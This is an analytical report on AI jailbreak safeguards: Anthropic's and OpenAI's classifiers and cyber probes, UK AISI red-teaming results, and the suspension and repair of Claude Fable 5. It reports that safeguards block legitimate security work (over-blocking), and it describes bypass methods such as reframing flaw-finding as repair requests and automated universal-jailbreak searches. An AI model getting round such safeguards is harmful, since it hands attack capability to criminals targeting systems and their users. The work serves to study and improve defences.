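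The final system had no known universal jailbreak when Anthropic published its results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's deployed classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes this search as hard to stop in a single exchange but likely to trigger many flags as it runs.

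Getting past a classifier can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack on the 2025 design and to 49% under another. Developers can't count on this loss, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that later Claude models could keep almost all their ability when a jailbreak evaded their classifiers.

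Some failures had causes other than misclassification. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Classifiers also can't protect traffic that never reaches them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's coverage had this gap for 11 months.

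Anthropic had an interest in good results from its own tests. It chose the questions, set the rewards and graded the answers with language models. But it also published several of the failures, and people who could earn the rewards spent thousands of hours looking for more. The tests are therefore more informative than a fixed list of old attacks, but they don't show how Anthropic's design compares with other developers' defences.

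### Combining defences in a controlled test

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study from the National University of Singapore, is a better source for that comparison. It covered 19 attacks and 15 publicly available defences, which checked the request, modified it before it reached the model, or checked the answer. Luo and Han gave competing attacks of the same type the same number of tries and counted a harmful goal as achieved if any try succeeded.

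No single defence was best in every respect. The best single input classifier cut attack success by 79.9% on average, and the best single output classifier cut it by 70.8%. Modifying the request achieved little on its own, at most 18.1%. Luo and Han then recommended three combinations for different needs:

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
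| Two input classifiers, one change to the request, three output classifiers | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two input and two output classifiers | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input classifiers | 86.7% | 9.6% | none |

These results suggest that a jailbreak that beats one layer is somewhat more likely than other jailbreaks to beat the next. In the second combination, the input classifiers alone left 17.7% of the original success rate, and the output classifiers alone left 16.3%. With both in place, 5.4% remained, compared with the 2.9% or so expected if they failed independently. Multiplying the layers' failure rates therefore makes a combination look safer than it is. But adding the second layer still stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that got past the first.

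The figures for attack success come from two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which were easy to jailbreak. Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly different set of harmful goals. The three combinations cut attack success by 84.8% to 100%. They also refused 1.2% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sounded dangerous. Neither model refused any of these prompts without the added defences.

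The fall from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's test is a cut of about 95%, almost the same as for the second combination. So public classifiers can also do well against known attacks. But the two tests used different models, goals and rules for counting success, so the results don't show which defence is better.

The Singapore study also has a gap that Anthropic's red-teaming partly fills. Luo and Han chose single-message attacks that worked against undefended models, and did not adapt them to the classifiers. They also left out the most advanced models, on which the attacks almost always failed in trial runs. A product builder could still use the study to choose a set of layers.

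### Why most flags are false alarms

Real attacks are rare, which creates a problem even for a very accurate classifier. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are attacks. Its classifier catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other exchanges:

- real attacks flagged: 100 × 95% = 95
- harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.05% ≈ 5,000
- share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

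More than 98% of the flags are false alarms. Even if the classifier caught all 100 attacks, only about 2% of the flags would be real. For half of them to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, and the figure of 100 is made up for this example. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were attacks, about two-thirds of the flags would be real.

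Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the service does with a flagged exchange. If it only blocks the answer, one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails, and most people will never notice. If it closes the user's account after a single flag, it could punish about 53 innocent people for every attacker. A service can also respond more mildly than by refusing, as Anthropic does when it sends requests flagged by Fable 5's cyber classifiers to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

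The same arithmetic shows why a second stage is useful. In Anthropic's trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges. Almost all of these would be harmless, and refusing them would ruin the service. The second stage, a stronger classifier, reduces the number refused to about 5,000.

Another safeguard can review conversations after the model has replied. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess its own conversations and assign each a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. That is far too many for automatic bans, but reviewers can use the priority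 scores to decide what to read first. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for attacks that both missed.

### The same method on cyber requests

False alarms are most common among users whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and many people in computer security do such work. Two other developers have built probes to detect cyber misuse, and their results show how much harder it is to avoid false alarms in this field.

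*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probe the researchers selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42.5% of attack requests that a language model had disguised. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced the overall error, at about a fiftieth of the cost of having that model read everything. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

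Reflection AI, another developer, had better results with a probe that keeps track of earlier parts of a long task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations in which the model used tools (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new conversations, while a general-purpose language model that read the text detected 72.7%.

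The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in this test, many of which involved security work. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. That is still about eleven times the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's weapons trial, though a detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long coding session than in a single request. Anthropic also set a wider safety margin for cyber requests to Fable 5.1 because that model has greater cyber skills.

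Alfano and colleagues then tested the probe on attacks that had succeeded against their company's model. An automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan had produced the attacks, and 8.27% of its attempts had succeeded. The probe would have cut that rate to 0.56%. It would also have reduced the number of harmful tasks for which at least one attack worked from 77 to 16, out of 88. The agent had never attacked a model with the probe in place, so it had no chance to look for ways around it.

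## Do safeguards hold when the request is for help with a cyberattack?

Skilled testers have usually been able to get past these safeguards. In 2026, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, within hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, did better. Four private firms attacked it and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which the company then tried to block.

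Cyber safeguards also obstruct a lot of legitimate work, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

### One request, two purposes

A request for help with a cyberattack may be worded exactly like a request for help preventing one, and the model's answer may be the same too. Suppose someone pastes the code of a hospital's appointment system into a chat and asks the model to find security flaws, and the model finds one that lets anybody read patients' records. The hospital's programmers could use that answer to repair the software, but a thief could use it to steal the records.

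Anthropic distinguishes legitimate security work from a cyberattack by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A security company running a penetration test breaks into a client's network with permission, and the same steps would be a crime without it. A model's only evidence is the conversation, and anyone can type that they have permission.

A more accurate classifier can't fully solve this problem. If 1,000 people send the hospital request in identical words and ten of them are thieves, the classifier must either block everyone, including 990 honest users, or let the ten thieves through. Real messages contain clues, such as the name of a company the user clearly doesn't work for, but a careful attacker leaves them out.

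An attacker can also combine steps that are each permissible, spread across several sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a user in its threat model. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time may not flag any of the steps.

Refusing all requests about flaws would be a poor solution. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security specialists, shared by the US government, that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers still gain something, because a public report or a fix can help them write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic therefore treats finding a flaw and writing the exploit as separate activities.

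### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security requests into four categories, according to how much harm they could do and how much they help defenders:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, or turning a flaw into an exploit | Block requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
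| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow requests; a block is probably a false positive |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The high-risk category covers much of security professionals' daily work, so Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block many legitimate requests.

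Some benign tasks look much like prohibited ones. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. A user might start either by uploading the same file and asking what a certain function does.

Finding flaws can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on what other models can do. If widely available models could find the same flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that defenders can repair it. If only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the request. A request could therefore go from high-risk to low-risk as competing models improve, even if its wording and Fable 5 stay the same. The rule is also difficult to apply in advance, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it.

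According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI allows users to look for flaws if a person leads the work. It prohibits chaining exploits against other people's live systems and having the model hunt for flaws by itself for long stretches. A monitor can observe how much of the work the model does alone more easily than it can guess a user's motives. But honest researchers automate their work too, so this rule also restricts some of them.

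### What caution costs defenders

Anthropic's safety margin allows for classifier errors. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80. A disguised attack that scores 55 would pass. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block it, along with every honest request that scores between 40 and 80. Fable 5's margin is wide, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Most of the requests this blocks unnecessarily are low-risk dual-use ones, but some are benign.

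OpenAI became more cautious at about the same time. It estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The safeguards also block requests from harmless users, so ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let them retry on a weaker model.

The company has measured how much security work its restrictions prevent. It runs a programme called Daybreak Blue that loosens them for vetted defenders, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the same kinds of task with and without that access:

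| Task | Completed with ordinary access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. With ordinary access, Astra completed about one in 40 tasks that asked for such an exploit. The model clearly had the skill, so the restrictions caused nearly all of the failures.

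Vetting works here because it establishes who is asking, which the text of a request doesn't show. Some restrictions remain after vetting. On a separate set of cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to take over trusted users' accounts, so OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who do this.

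### What a complete bypass would release

The value of a cyber jailbreak depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by testing models with their safeguards switched off. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and hadn't deliberately left a way in.

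GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's news report *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. The test did not measure how often a jailbreak would work on the public version.

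AI models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The network had common weaknesses, such as unpatched software, and no active defences. The two models' success rates aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but the later model succeeded in all 12 attempts on a network that UK AISI considers its hardest.

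As models improve, the same jailbreak becomes more dangerous. A safeguard that lets through one attack in 1,000 may be good enough for a weak model but not for a much stronger one. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

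### Tests with the safeguards switched on

The main results for OpenAI's models, starting with the most recent, are:

| Model and release date | Attackers | What they found | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private firms | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated searches | New jailbreaks that obtained help with writing exploits | OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them |
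| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to block each one; UK AISI expected more |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | OpenAI's automated searches | A universal jailbreak with a 10.0% success rate | Success rate fell to 0% for that attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | A universal jailbreak after six hours | UK AISI couldn't check the final version |

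Part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement comes from the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra's own refusals blocked 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate this gain. The OpenAI system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly on it. If the 59% comes from similar prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol may be more resistant in general than that figure suggests. But half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data. Astra did well on the whole set, which suggests that it did more than memorize old attacks.

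An 8.5% failure rate would still be too high if refusals were the only safeguard, since someone who made ten independent tries would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6 Astra therefore has several other checks. Detectors that monitor the model's activations, like the probes in the previous section, can pause an answer while another check assesses whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for cyber topics and passes relevant ones to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

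OpenAI tested this whole system by repeating old jailbreaks, trying variations of them and searching automatically for new techniques. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. The automatic search did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development. One measured part of the automated testing took about 200,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack.

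The four private firms had to meet a demanding standard. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, then how much of its ability the model kept. The firms' result may therefore leave out techniques that unlocked only a few minor answers or badly damaged the model's performance. It also doesn't mean that no serious jailbreak exists, since OpenAI found some itself.

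The card's safeguards chapter reports no UK AISI test of GPT-6 Astra, though the institute's testers had beaten the safeguards of both earlier models. Without a result from the same team, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better safeguards and how much from different attackers.

### Repairs between rounds

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before launch, reporting its jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the system. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of attacking skill.

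Success on long tasks matters because OpenAI's defence relies on such tasks being harder to jailbreak. The company argues that substantial help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the work becomes slow and expensive if each one needs a separate jailbreak. Even a weak safeguard could then stop most attacks, as in the previous section's ten-step example. A safeguard that caught 10% of harmful steps at random would miss only about 0.5% of 50-step attacks.

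However, the steps aren't independent if one technique works on all of them. An attacker whose universal jailbreak gets through the first step is likely to get through most of the others. This is why OpenAI focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on those that work on a single task.

OpenAI also searched for such jailbreaks with computers, using over 700,000 hours of A100-equivalent computing, or about 80 years on a single chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of security tasks in which the model may use its tools hundreds of times:

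| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The first version of the safeguards prevented about 88% of the successes the jailbroken model would otherwise have had, and the mitigations prevented the rest. But the resulting 0% success rate applies only to this attack, and UK AISI's experts found other universal jailbreaks within hours.

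Private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed all the problems they found. Although OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, UK AISI expected that more red-teaming would produce jailbreaks similar to the ones it had reported.

UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work by experts. It obtained forbidden output for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers had also found serious cyber jailbreaks, and the launch version blocked all of those that OpenAI had verified. This is evidence that the updates helped, but it doesn't show whether they stopped UK AISI's jailbreak.

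### When a bypass counts as universal

Statements about universal jailbreaks are hard to compare between developers because organizations use different criteria. OpenAI asked the firms that tested GPT-5.6 to find techniques that produced forbidden output on several examples, as a first filter before trying them on longer tasks. UK AISI looks for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic applies the term to methods that unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

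Even if nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a narrower one may still get past its safeguards. The technique that Amazon researchers reported, for instance, could defeat a classifier without unblocking a wide range of attacks. A technique could also work on a whole test set and still not meet Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, if the test set covered only a few kinds of attack. Comparing claims about jailbreaks requires knowing which requests the testers tried, how many succeeded and how useful the answers were.

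Anthropic's description of the four categories explains what Fable 5's classifiers should block, with dozens of examples, but doesn't report how often attackers got past them. It therefore doesn't show whether the classifiers apply the rules correctly to disguised requests.

### Why cyber safeguards lag behind

UK AISI's results for OpenAI are consistent with its tests of other systems. It found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on models released up to October 2025.

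The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed ten minutes to produce a universal jailbreak for the first, because a publicly known technique worked. For the second, experts had to develop a new technique, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort. The institute often found the same models much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harm, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

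Developers build some safeguards for a single kind of harm, so a classifier trained to recognise requests about biological weapons won't block requests for malicious software. Dual use also makes cyberattack requests harder to block. A developer can block most detailed questions about making a weapon without losing many customers, but blocking every question about software flaws would make a coding model much less useful.

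OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6's misuse monitor gave a similar result. The monitor caught 94.8% of difficult examples of harmful biology content and 80.6% of those for cyber. The two sets of examples differed, so the cyber ones may have been harder. Even so, the monitor missed about one in five of them, and stopping those depended on the other layers of safeguards.

Developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public red-teaming competition. The two were barely related. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into building and testing them.

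A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve with it. For example, it may understand a language or code that a smaller monitoring model can't read. The model a product builder picks for its high capability scores therefore may not be the best protected.

The institute still values safeguards that a determined expert can beat, because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This gives defenders time to fix software and prepare. Open-weight models limit that delay. They were four to eight months behind the leading closed models in late 2025, according to outside estimates that the institute cites.

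### What testers can see and attackers can't

The times in these tests don't directly predict how long a criminal would need. Developers gave most of the testers information that ordinary users never get:

| Test | Extra access |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own red-teamers | The model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies |
| GPT-6 Astra, private firms | Feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt |
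| GPT-5.6, private firms | The safety reasoner's private reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers |
| GPT-5.6, UK AISI | The same, and the exact wording of the policies |
| OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, UK AISI in 2025 | Unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the monitors' reasoning |

In the biosecurity tests, OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that UK AISI could examine the parts separately.

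A tester who learns which layer of safeguards blocked an attempt can work on that layer alone, whereas an ordinary user often sees only a refusal and has to guess at the cause. A combination lock illustrates how much knowing the layer can help. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether it has opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve the wheels one at a time, in at most 40 tries.

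The amount of access testers have may also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's published descriptions suggest that the private firms saw less of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards than of GPT-5.6's, since only the GPT-5.6 card mentions access to the safety reasoner's thoughts. Less access would have made Astra harder to break even if its safeguards were no better.

Ordinary attackers also risk losing their accounts, and most are less skilled than UK AISI's experts. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one in its biological test. Six hours is therefore probably too low an estimate for a lone outsider attacking GPT-5.5.

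But attackers also have some advantages. They have no deadline, as with Anthropic's public challenge, and they can open new accounts and share what they learn. Once someone publishes a technique, the next attacker may need very little skill or time, as with the system that an expert unlocked in ten minutes.

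## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was repaired after a reported jailbreak?

According to Anthropic's figures, the repair blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The published figures don't show whether it made other jailbreaks harder.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The company repaired the model under this pressure, though officials and security specialists disagreed about whether it had a dangerous flaw.

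### The launch and the suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

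Anthropic had tested Fable 5 for jailbreaks before the launch. Outside researchers in a reward programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests in single messages, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

UK AISI got further in a short test. Anthropic said the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Citing the model's documentation, CNAS reports that the testers had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic released the model anyway. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that they could be detected before anyone used them on a large scale.

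Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon offers Claude models on its cloud, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone about the problem. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic. According to CNAS, officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received a report of only one.

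At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

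### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what outsiders know about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She had set up programmes for reporting software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

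She described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as a repair. They then did several steps by hand to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs.

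A model has to find a software flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can also reveal where the flaws are. Kahn points out that an attacker could use this to look for weak points.

The test scripts are dual use too. Suppose a library's website has a flaw that reveals every reader's borrowing history to anyone who types a certain character into the search box. To check a repair, a programmer writes a script that types the character. The script should reveal the histories on the old version of the site and nothing on the repaired one. But it would work on any other library's website that still ran the old version, so the test is also a proof of concept.

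This overlap may explain why descriptions of the report differ. Moussouris described scripts for testing repairs. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. Anthropic's statement on June 12 mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws. Its longer account on June 30 added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

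Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how many attempts the researchers made, how often they succeeded or what the work cost. As a result, no public figure shows how often the jailbreak that led to the suspension worked before the repair.

### How dangerous was it?

The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model. Axios reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

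There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too risky to release to the public without extra safeguards. If the technique also worked on harder targets, every day of delay could have helped attackers find flaws that no other public model could find.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. To check this, it gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

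This is good evidence that the answers in the report were of little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because easy tasks can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would have used the technique on code whose flaws only Fable 5's underlying model could find, to see whether the classifiers let those answers through. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

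Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed any safeguard. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considered doing this work the most valuable thing a model could do for them. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

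Moussouris's view of export controls came partly from experience. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was in the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the wording and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

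Anthropic's position was between hers and the government's. It accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but said that the request fell within its classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic's position fits the public evidence best. The researchers did bypass a safeguard, because Fable 5 gave them help that it had refused when they asked differently, but the bypass was apparently minor.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what the researchers found. Stamos had, however, spoken to technical staff involved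 in the dispute.

The administration dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer and she already had strong views on export controls, which are better reasons to treat her judgement with some caution. But her description of the tests is broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the bypass even though it considered the problem minor. Over about two weeks, it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, then trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

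In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws, so someone who tried the Amazon technique after the repair might still have learned about them from this weaker model. The repair keeps useful help from an attacker only when a task is too hard for Opus 4.8 but not for Fable 5. It probably made little practical difference for the tasks in the report.

Anthropic said that the classifier added in the repair flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers, including those for biology, had together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If the repair raised that rate by one percentage point, 2,000 more sessions a day would fall back to the weaker model in a coding tool with 200,000 daily sessions.

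Anthropic doesn't want its classifiers to block benign uses such as debugging and fixing known flaws. The repair led them to wrongly block more of this work, much as Moussouris had predicted. A classifier could block the technique after all, but it also hindered defenders somewhat.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this verdict and attributes it to Anthropic.

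An outside test is valuable, especially one by the department that had ordered the suspension, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement which attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent or how often it succeeded. Both versions received the same praise, so it doesn't show how much the repair added.

### The return

The government restored access in two stages. On June 26 it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Poireault says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could limit who used it.

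The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to actively look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

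Anthropic also offered government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release. The government received the repair, test results and commitments at about the same time, so its decision doesn't show that it would have accepted the new classifier alone.

### What the 99% figure leaves out

The figure of over 99% covers only the reported technique, and attackers can switch to another. Suppose they know five ways to jailbreak a model, which work in 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of attempts. If the developer fixes the model so that the most successful one works less than 1% of the time, it can truthfully say that it blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. But an attacker who knows all five can use the next one and still succeed 40% of the time, so the repair has cut their best success rate by only a third.

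The benefit is larger if the techniques have something in common. A classifier that had learned only the wording in the Amazon report would stop little else. Anthropic says that its classifier targets the behaviour, so it may also catch other wordings and related requests. If the repair in the example also cut the success rates of the second and third techniques to 5%, the attacker's best remaining rate would be 20%. Anthropic's announcement gives figures only for the reported technique, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

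The figure would also be stronger evidence if it came from adaptive attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether anyone adapted them. It says that in the few cases where the technique still gets an answer, the information isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 showed that a developer can stop one universal jailbreak completely while testers still find others. To measure Fable 5's general resistance to jailbreaks, testers would need to attack the old and new versions with the same skills, access and time, and look for new techniques on each. CAISI had both versions and may have done this, but Anthropic's one-sentence summary doesn't include results.

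### Other reported jailbreaks

People had claimed other jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the suspension. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt shortly after launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The claim remains disputed unless someone independently checks what the model revealed.

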